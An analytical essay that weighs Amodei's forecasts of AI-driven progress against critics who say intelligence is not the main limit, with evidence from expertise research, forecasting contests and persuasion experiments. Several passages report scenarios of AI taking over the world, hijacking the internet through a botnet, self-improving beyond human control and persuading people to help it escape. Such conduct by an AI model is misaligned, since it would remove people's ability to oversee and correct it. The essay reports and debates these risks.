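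In his interview with Douthat, Amodei applied his argument to minds well beyond powerful AI. He doubted that a "Machine God" would do much better than 100 million geniuses in areas such as biology, partly because nobody can get a medicine approved without complying with the law or changing it. He found talk of turning a moon into a computer to make an AI god a little sensationalistic and beside the point, although he also expects AI to be the biggest thing that has ever happened to humanity.

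*The Adolescence of Technology* focuses more on what AI could do against people's wishes. Amodei wrote that a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He didn't think the lack of a body would prevent this, because the AI could take control of existing robots, and people already carry out instructions from others they have never met. He also thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously.

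In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain" and called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

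His forecast for medicine has hardly changed in that time. In October 2024 he imagined his list of medical advances arriving in 7 to 12 years if AI developed quickly, or between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which is the same period.

In 2024 he played down how much AI building better AI would affect the world. He now thinks the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He can hold this view without changing his medical forecast, because taking over computers involves few of the slow physical steps needed to develop a medicine. But the new view makes one assumption behind that forecast more important.

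### Whether AI would stay near the level of the best humans

Amodei expects AI to become more than slightly better than the best humans, as his footnote on AI building better AI shows. Critics who say he assumes otherwise are mistaken, but his estimate does have the flaw they describe. He arrived at a tenfold increase by imagining many more talented researchers, and he didn't raise the figure for later years, when the researchers would be better. If AI starts building its own successors within a year or two, systems far more capable than the original geniuses could be doing the research for most of the decade.

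Amodei discounts this because he thinks factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect. In the example of three eight-month rounds, that is a good reason to think that *L* will stay at eight months, because the cells determine how long a round takes, but a weaker reason to think that *n* will stay at three. Amodei says that researchers have to repeat experiments some "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. But they also repeat experiments because they guessed wrong, and a better mind would guess wrong less often. In another footnote, he accepts that AI might learn more from the first round and so focus the second on the key questions.

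If a far more intelligent system needed only one round, each discovery would take eight months instead of two years. Amodei doesn't estimate how far the number of rounds could fall, so his forecast could be several times too slow. But a single round still takes eight months, so this objection doesn't support a forecast of cures within days.

METR found that AI drove most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that METR estimated AI's share at perhaps 80%, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, faster progress in AI doesn't show how many rounds of experiments a better AI would need in biology.

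The speed limit Amodei proposes probably wouldn't keep AI near the human level for a decade either. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Without extensions, even a 90-day wait would allow up to four new generations a year, or 20 in five years. There would be fewer in practice, because each generation also takes time to build.

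### What Amodei thinks impossible and what he thinks undesirable

Amodei sometimes predicts slow change because he thinks nature prevents faster change, and sometimes because he thinks people shouldn't want it. Only the first kind of prediction shows what he thinks intelligence can do.

| Possible development | Amodei's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a physical law | Impossible | Nature doesn't allow it |
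| A century of progress in biology in one year | Very unlikely | Experiments take time and must follow one another |
| Uploading a human mind into software | Almost certainly possible, but probably not within five to ten years of powerful AI | Technical and social obstacles |
| Forcing people to accept the benefits of AI | Wrong | Coercion is unethical |
| An AI building its own society on Mars | Perhaps possible, but not the aim | AI should improve human society |
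| Stopping AI development | Infeasible and undesirable | Authoritarian states might get ahead, and people would lose the benefits |

The last row combines two judgements, and someone could accept one without the other. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part. Their participation would remove the worry about authoritarian states, so his answer would show how much weight he gives his other reasons.

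Amodei also wants to limit the pace of change. He wrote in 2024 that the pace he described was probably close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the danger with a scenario in which the past century's events happen ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The danger is a good reason to want slower change, but it isn't evidence that faster change is impossible.

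Both kinds of reason affect the medical forecast. Experiments unavoidably take time, but the trials also take time because the AI Amodei imagines obeys the law and waits for approval. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives no separate estimate for an AI that ignored these constraints, so readers can't tell how much of the five to ten years comes from biology and how much from waiting for approval.

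## The case that intelligence is not the main limit on progress

Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up on the assumption that a shortage of talented researchers holds biology back. Other writers think progress depends mostly on experiments, equipment, accumulated know-how and people's willingness to change, so they expect much less from extra intelligence than Amodei or RobertM does.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is one example used to argue that intelligence is not the main limit on progress. It brought some of the world's best physicists together at Los Alamos. *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence*, a September 2026 opinion column in News India Times, cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos accounted for just 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80%. But a share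 of the cost doesn't show what limited the project's speed. The physicists were indispensable despite their small share of the cost, and better ones might have found a cheaper way to produce the uranium.

The people who hold this position have different reasons for it, and evidence against one of those reasons may leave the others standing.

### Thinkism

In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the idea that people or machines can solve problems just by thinking cleverly enough. He imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said "not much" would happen the next day. The people he was criticising expected something much like Yudkowsky's one-week scenario.

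Kelly (2017) argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Researchers have to get them from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He added that a simulation runs faster than what it models only because it leaves something out, and that checking it against reality has to happen in real time.

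In 2008 Kevin Kelly thought a smarter-than-human machine was probably possible. By 2017 he called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence consists of many abilities that don't form a single scale. His argument that progress depends on experiments holds under either view, since any mind would lack the same data without them.

However, Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and denies only that discoveries would be instant. Amodei agrees. Kelly goes further when he suggests that thinking may be only a small part of science, but his examples don't show this. He claims that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. That is too strong, because they might find something in old data that others had missed.

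Yudkowsky made the most direct reply in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about a different critic. He accepted that any learner needs some experience, but pointed out that this doesn't mean it needs a lot. One of his examples is a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. A learner who knows nothing about the coin can use Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next flip as

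$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

The estimate starts at 50%, rises to 69% after eight heads and three tails, and reaches 72.8% after 146 heads and 54 tails. A very simple method therefore comes close to the true value after about a dozen flips and very close after 200.

The example also shows how Kelly could be right. If each flip took eight months and had to follow the one before, 200 flips would take 133 years, and no observer, however intelligent, could reliably learn the figure from two flips. A cleverer observer would need another source of information, such as a scan of how the metal is distributed inside the coin. Yudkowsky's reply exposes Kelly's failure to show how many experiments are necessary, but Yudkowsky doesn't show this either.

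The same column describes a case that supports both of them. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River because a design that worked in small models didn't work at full size. The Wrights tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. They needed those tests, as Kelly would expect, but choosing a wind tunnel was also good thinking because it replaced slow, dangerous flights with quick, cheap measurements.

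### Culture, tools and institutions

Yudkowsky was answering the critic François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras. In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which Yudkowsky quotes at length, Chollet argued that most human problem-solving ability lies outside individual brains, in language, books, computers and institutions. He also argued that if brains mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional control over the world and would solve its major outstanding problems, which they mostly don't. He expected a superhuman AI to face the same limits.

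The economist Noah Smith gives an example of such knowledge on his blog, Noahpinion. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss knows how the company does it. The method consists of many small tricks, each known to different employees, who may not even notice that they are using them. Nobody has written the method down, so even a brilliant newcomer couldn't learn it by reading.

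*Limits to Learning* takes the argument furthest, claiming that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none". It asks whether readers would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Choosing the papers, which sounds better, wouldn't show that data matter more than intelligence, because the papers would contain fifty years of other people's thinking as well as fifty years of data. The essay also says that evolution adapted human brains to imitate and absorb culture, which is itself an important difference from chimpanzee brains.

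Yudkowsky had two replies to Chollet's point about clever people. The first was that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so the achievements of the mathematician John von Neumann tell us little about a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster. The second used the Go program AlphaGo Zero as an example. People had built up knowledge of Go over many generations, and no individual could have reinvented it. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any person.

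AlphaGo Zero disproves the general claim that a single system can't overtake an accumulated culture, but it doesn't show that one could do so in medicine. As *Limits to Learning* points out, a program can play unlimited games of Go against itself, but it can't generate unlimited facts about the human body that way.

Others reply that AI systems could form a culture of their own. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in a 2026 essay in *Science* that every earlier intelligence explosion was social, according to a summary in *The Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky made the related point that human groups combine their abilities badly. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who were working together online. AI systems could share what they learn much faster than people can by talking, and could copy it to new systems without training each one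 from the start.

This answers Chollet on storing and passing on knowledge, but less convincingly on where new knowledge would come from. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, warns that people's ideas become more alike when everyone uses similar AI models. A million copies of one model might share the same blind spots, so they could be less inventive than their number suggests. They would also need a way to learn unwritten skills. Smith suggests that companies refining rare earth metals could record their workers' movements with smart glasses, gloves and sensors. An AI could then propose small improvements for the company to test one after another. He asks readers to imagine firms improving their production processes five times faster than they do today.

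That would be a large gain, but Smith says it depends on handling huge amounts of data quickly, not on raw intelligence. His proposal shows how machines could overcome the limit Chollet describes, but it also supports Chollet's view that brilliance isn't what's scarce.

### Chollet's later argument about an upper limit

In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Chollet argues that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better computers and instruments, but its progress hasn't exploded. He cites work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries over the past century or more. The ratings showed roughly steady progress, although the number of scientists had grown exponentially. Chollet expects AI to meet the same growing friction, though he calls this an intuition rather than a proof.

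In March 2026 he proposed a different kind of limit in a series of posts that Smith quotes. He wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than building a tower higher, because an almost perfect ball has little room for improvement. Machines would also be faster and have better memories, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

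Smith explains the idea in terms of how much information a mind can extract from data. If a learner extracts a share *s* of the useful information, a perfect learner given the same data can extract at most 1/*s* times as much. That is about 11% more than people extract if their share is 90%, and ten times as much if their share is 10%. The posts don't estimate this share, so they don't show that people are close to the limit.

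Smith accepts that Chollet could be right about individual minds but disputes his claim about tools. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules that explained human language and made little progress. AI systems then learned to use language without anyone finding such rules. Smith thinks other phenomena, perhaps including economies and turbulent air, may follow patterns too complicated for one person to grasp or explain to another. If so, a team of people with ordinary computers couldn't match an AI that used those patterns directly. This is a substantive reply to Chollet, but language is so far Smith's main example, and some of the other phenomena may be too chaotic for people or AI to predict.

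### From invention to everyday use

Kelly and Chollet write mainly about discovery. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, focuses more on what happens afterwards. They prefer to talk about power rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, but are vastly more powerful because they have better technology.

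They separate three stages of progress, each with its own speed limit:

- *Invention:* Researchers develop new AI methods. They need computing power and experiments, and some lessons come only from real use.
- *Application:* Developers turn those methods into products. They have to find out what goes wrong in practice, which takes longest where mistakes are dangerous.
- *Adoption:* People and organisations change how they work. Habits, training and law all limit the pace.

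Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors at first, and owners took decades to redesign their buildings and routines around them.

Narayanan applied this view to AI research in September 2026, commenting on Anthropic's chart of how much of that work its models now do. He argued that handing tasks to an AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that automating a process doesn't guarantee faster progress. His evidence comes from programming, where a year earlier many people had expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point. They release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects something similar in most office jobs. AI might do every task that people can specify, but people would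 still do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to specify.

AI research is a harder case for Narayanan. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic's engineers merge, and METR thinks AI caused most of the recent doubling in the models' rate of improvement. If that is right, delegating tasks did speed up progress. But a doubling is moderate given how much of the code AI writes, which is roughly what we would expect if Narayanan is right.

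*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the *AI 2027* team's reply to the original essay, argues that adoption is already fast, with professionals such as doctors using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. In the *AI 2027* scenario, slow adoption elsewhere also matters less because the crucial work takes place inside an AI company, which can use its own systems immediately. The point about the company directly answers the claim that adoption limits AI research. The point about doctors is weaker, because a doctor can use a chatbot every day without the hospital treating more patients. Programmers adopted AI very quickly, but by Narayanan's account the results were still modest.

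Another reply is that an AI acting for itself wouldn't need customers or a regulator's approval. Yudkowsky asks why a system that could design its own biological machinery would still depend on most of what the human economy produces. Such a system could avoid waiting for people to adopt its technology, but it would still have to invent the machinery, build it and test it.

This reply doesn't answer a forecast about medicine or economic growth, because patients don't benefit from an AI that works only for itself. But it is directly relevant to whether people could control AI as they control other technologies. Narayanan partly agrees with his critics on this question. He thinks people need to remain a bottleneck to stay in control, and that full recursive self-improvement could remove them from the process. He therefore considers such self-improvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence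 itself. If people have to protect the human bottleneck with regulation, it isn't a permanent limit on what AI can do.

### Ideas that become harder to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether a very large gap in intelligence would arise. He disputes the claim that AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. The tightest constraint also limits growth, so better algorithms may not help much if chips or electricity run short.

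Research can quickly become harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to The Korea Times' version of the column on AI and intelligence (2026). AI could supply more researchers. If their number grew 25-fold a year, the rate in Forethought's paper, it would increase 18-fold in about 11 months. But faster progress would use up the easy ideas sooner, so the number of researchers needed would rise faster than it did in the past.

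Whether self-improvement keeps going depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. In the simplest model, an improvement of size 1 makes possible another of size *k*, which makes possible another of size *k*², and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simple model, that means *k* is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the feedback adds only 11% to 25% to the original improvement. Naam still expects very rapid progress in AI, warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it, and says better data are needed. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight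 line than to an exponential curve.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has kept growing exponentially because people deliberately look for ways round bottlenecks. This is a good answer to the claim that a bottleneck must stop growth for good, but it is weaker support for very fast results, because the economy took generations to get round many of its bottlenecks. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that science had recently advanced at a steady pace, but he blamed human bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to slow a single unified AI. He may be right, but a unified AI would still need instruments and materials.

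Thorstad's critique also does not address the bypass claim, which is about what a mind far above the human level could do once it existed. Smith, who published Naam's article, expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike even without an intelligence explosion.

### How its predictions differ

Few of these writers deny that AI will speed up progress. They disagree with Amodei when they claim that, beyond roughly the level of today's best experts, other inputs matter more than further intelligence. This strong form of their position leads to different predictions from the other two.

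| Situation | The bypass claim | Amodei | Intelligence is not the main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biology laboratory gets a far better AI but no new equipment | Results come very much faster | Better experiments, with a minimum time for each project | A modest gain, then a wait for equipment and data |
| A laboratory gets more equipment but no better AI | Much less gain than from a better AI | A useful gain | More gain than from a better AI |
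| AI does nearly every specifiable task in a profession | A sudden leap in results | A large gain where few slow steps remain | No sudden leap |
| Ten years after powerful AI arrives | More than a century of medical progress | 50 to 100 years of medical progress | Much less than 50 years |

The comparison between the two laboratories is the most informative because it varies one input at a time. Overall economic figures are harder to interpret. Smith thinks machines are already smarter than people in many ways, yet he notes that daily life has hardly changed and productivity growth is decent but unremarkable. All three positions can explain this at present. Supporters of the bypass claim can say that the gap is still too small, and Amodei allows five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. The view that intelligence isn't the main limit would be much harder to defend if ordinary laboratories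 received only better AI and then made ten times as many major discoveries, year after year.

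## How much thinking ability above the human level is worth

The first point that divides the three positions is whether extra thinking ability keeps helping beyond the level of the best humans. Nobody has yet tested this directly by giving ordinary laboratories a far better AI and counting their discoveries for several years, but there is some indirect evidence. Part of it comes from differences between people, which researchers can study in much more detail than the single step from chimpanzees to humans. The rest comes from tasks in which machines have matched or surpassed people.

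### What experts have that novices lack

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) reviews research on human expertise to assess how far AI might exceed people, and how soon. Novices have to reason slowly through a problem and often still get it wrong, because they don't know which facts matter. Experts have *mental representations*, stored patterns they use to recognise what a situation means, what to expect next and what usually works. For example, an experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, the firefighter runs a mental simulation, such as imagining how a rescue harness would press on someone's body.

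People build these patterns through practice with feedback, which some jobs provide very little of. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts get a different problem each time and may never learn the answer. The field must also contain regularities to learn. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein think long-term political forecasting has almost none. They point out that the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can know how.

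Sotala argues that AI could improve on both the patterns and the simulations. People's mental simulations usually include only about three causes and six steps. Klein describes a professor who used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less skilled experts named only two of these factors and couldn't simulate the response. An AI with enough computing power could include thousands of variables and correct its model whenever a prediction failed.

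The best evidence that people leave room for improvement comes from *superforecasters*, the top performers in a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run. Most of them had no special knowledge of the questions. After a year, they had an average error score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. The other participants must therefore have missed a lot that they could have worked out.

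Sotala adds that it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of intelligence stopped at exactly the level that the physical constraints on human brains allow. This is a good argument against a limit exactly at the human level, but the limit could be only slightly higher, at least in fields with few regularities to find.

The step from human experts to machines has other weaknesses. Sotala assumes that AI expertise will consist of roughly human-like representations, because there is no serious rival account of how expertise works. If machines work differently, studies of human memory may reveal little about them. Even if the assumption is right, better memory takes more than extra memory chips. Sotala notes that people with good working memories may just be better at ignoring what is irrelevant, and an engineer would have to discover how to build that skill. Extra variables help only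 if they are the right ones. The Polish forecast overestimated how quickly unemployment would rise because the government was more reluctant to close factories than it had claimed. A model with a thousand other economic variables could have made the same mistake.

Sotala concludes that an AI might become a dominant power within days or weeks, because nothing in the research sets a longer minimum. But the lack of a known minimum is weak support for such a short time, since it could equally mean that nobody knows how to estimate one.

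### What happens to very gifted children

If intelligence stopped mattering somewhere below the top of the human range, exceptionally able people would achieve no more than very able ones. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth can test this. Researchers identified more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people between 1972 and 1997 and have followed them through their lives. They compared the most able quarter of the top 1% with the least able quarter of the same 1%. Sotala reports these results:

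| Group | Earned a doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | About 1% | Not given | About 1% |
| Least able quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Most able quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| A separate group, about 1 in 10,000 | Not given | Not given | 19% |

There is no sign of a plateau here. The most able quarter were about twice as likely to earn a patent as the least able quarter, and more than seven times as likely to get tenure at a leading university. However, talent may not explain the whole difference, because a child who stands out at school may also get better teaching, more encouragement and a place at a better university.

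Another reason tenure is a poor measure of returns to intelligence is that candidates compete for a limited number of posts. If every scientist became twice as able, they might discover much more, but no more of them would have tenure at a top-50 university. Patents are a better measure because one person's patent doesn't usually stop someone else from getting one, but a patent count doesn't measure how valuable the patents are.

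### Why the trend may not continue

Even if greater ability brings steady gains within the human range, the gains beyond that range could be very different. Suppose existing data could settle 100 scientific problems, and each extra unit of ability lets a researcher solve a tenth of those still unsolved. Researchers with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 solve 10, 19 and 27 problems, and one with an ability of 30 solves 96. The first three results lie close to a straight line, but extending that line to an ability of 30 would predict about 250 solutions, when there are only 100 problems.

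The trend could also become steeper. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long over each step, so the project takes four times as long as it should. Large projects contain plans within plans, so a twofold advantage at each of ten levels would multiply to more than a thousandfold. Some tasks are also impossible for a person below a certain level of ability, so a small improvement can make the difference between failure and success.

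Second Thoughts illustrates this with a puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. One way to find how far the fly travels is to add up an endless series of shorter and shorter trips, but it is much easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. According to a well-known story, John von Neumann gave the answer immediately, and when someone suggested that he knew the trick, he said he had added up the series. A fast enough thinker can solve the puzzle without the trick, but no amount of extra intelligence can improve on the correct answer.

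Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The answer depends on how often human researchers miss a breakthrough that their existing data would support. Studies of gifted people can't measure how often this happens, because they compare people with one another rather than with what the best possible use of the data would achieve.

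### Where machines have passed people

Computers are vastly better than people at multiplying large numbers. At chess, they win nearly every game, but their lead is smaller than the results suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* measures this lead by how many pawns a computer can give up before the game and still match the best humans. When Deep Blue won in 1997, giving up one pawn would have put people ahead again. The figure is now about 2.4 pawns. According to Second Thoughts, a computer that gave up its queen, worth eight or nine pawns, couldn't beat the champion.

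In Go, machines also learned faster. Sotala estimates that the versions of AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year in total. Lee Sedol had been a professional since 1995, about two decades before AlphaGo beat him. But Go and chess are unusually favourable to machines, because a program practising against itself gets more of the feedback that experts need than almost any human profession provides.

Chaotic systems are at the other extreme. Amodei lists them among the limits on what AI could do because small errors grow exponentially, and a standard approximation shows how severe this limit is. If the error in measuring the starting conditions is δ, it grows to about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after a time *t*, where λ (the Lyapunov exponent) is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error that the user can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving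 for *t* gives the forecast horizon:

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely divides δ by 1,000. This adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon, however long it was before.

For example, suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day, and that the tolerable error is 100 times the starting error. The forecast is then useful for about 13 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate extend it by 20 days, to 33. Another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more days. The formula assumes a perfect model of the system, so a real forecast would usually fail sooner.

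A cleverer forecaster can design better instruments and models, but can't change how quickly the errors grow. It may not need to if it can adjust as events unfold, as a pilot lands a plane by correcting its course without predicting every gust of wind. Sotala argues that strategy works similarly, since skilled people rarely plan for every possibility and succeed because they respond well to whatever happens. A superintelligence that couldn't foresee events a year ahead could still react to them better than its opponents.

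It is also unclear how far this formula applies to politics. Tetlock's superforecasters predicted events 300 days away better than others predicted events 100 days away. If chaotic growth of errors had set both horizons, tripling the horizon would have required the cube of the original precision. In the weather example, that means measurements 10,000 times more precise. The superforecasters had no such advantage in information, so the other forecasters must have been limited mainly by how they used what they knew. This doesn't show how close the superforecasters were to the limit set by chaos.

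### A prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the best humans are close to the limit in many areas. In 2025 they made two predictions that could test this view, both quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. They predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". By trained humans, they meant "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". Their reason was that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove because much of the outcome is random.

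The closest test of the first prediction is a series of matches run by the forecasting website Metaculus, in which a team of its top human forecasters answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots, or AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is too small to show that either team is better, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good.

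Individual AIs have had more striking successes. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. But the Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and people compete in it individually. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. In Wilson's ranking of individual humans and bots, people still took the top four places.

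Another comparison comes from ForecastBench, a test with both statistical questions and questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the researchers had to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although teams are known to do better.

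ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for its market questions, so a system could do well by copying that price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters and found that none beat the price they were given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't beat it either. A system may therefore need very little independent judgement to match superforecasters on these questions.

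Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction still held at the beginning of December 2026, because AI had caught up with a trained human team but hadn't meaningfully beaten one. The Metaculus questions are not all about geopolitics, but the comparison otherwise matches the prediction well, since the humans work as a team and *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros use AI tools too. A critic claims in *AI is not normal technology* that the essay's predictions are already false or soon will be. That claim is premature for this prediction, although it may yet prove right. We would expect a tie both if AI were levelling off at the human limit and if it were about to pass that limit.

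### How much better forecasts could get

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks forecasters may already be near the limit of possible accuracy. The study found that markets were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and 6% more accurate at predicting film takings. Astral Codex Ten replies that sport is designed to be unpredictable, since leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Metaculus's Pro forecasters, who answer mostly geopolitical questions, improve on always answering 50% by about three times as much as the markets do in sport.

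Astral Codex Ten gives a 70% chance that AIs will go far beyond top humans, but expects the gain on each forecasting question to be modest. Suppose a market dominated by excellent human forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen. The best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, according to three estimates. The highest figure assumes that human forecasters are as far from perfect as top chess players are. The calculations are very approximate and relied partly on AI, so they are better as illustrations than as forecasts.

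Even the lowest of them could be useful. If an AI accurately put half of these questions at 64% and the other half at 36%, it would give the events that happened an average probability of 54%. Somebody deciding whether to build a factory would care about the difference between 64% and 36%, but the market would give both groups of questions the same probability.

Some of AI's present strength also comes from doing more work rather than from better judgement. Telling the Future says that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its writer a week, and mentions one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into almost $2 million in seven months by having an AI place bets on the prediction market Kalshi. The profits came from other people's mistakes, and he told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat this on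 a larger scale because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for it.

AI may also be weaker at the forecasts that matter most for decisions. For example, a government considering a new policy needs to forecast the crime rate both with and without it. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these conditional questions.

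### A prediction about persuasion

AI has done much better against people in tests of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 participants and 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change with the effect of a chat about something unrelated.

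The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than that. In a later experiment, professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. This didn't significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead disappeared. The unrestricted AI wrote almost 300 words per message, with hardly any delay, and made about 37 factual claims in each conversation, compared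 with about 12 for the restricted AI. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

This suggests that AI's advantage came mostly from supplying information faster, which in Bostrom's terms resembles speed superintelligence more than quality superintelligence. The restricted AI might have done better if its developers had trained it to write short messages, so the tie doesn't prove that AI and debaters argue equally well. But the experiment gives little evidence that current AI has discovered arguments much more persuasive than those people can come up with.

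None of these conversations tested whether AI can persuade people "to act against their own self-interest", because people usually lose nothing by agreeing with a policy. The last experiment came closer by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Donating costs the giver money, but people often want to help children, and losing a few pence is very different from handing over one's savings or helping an AI escape human control.

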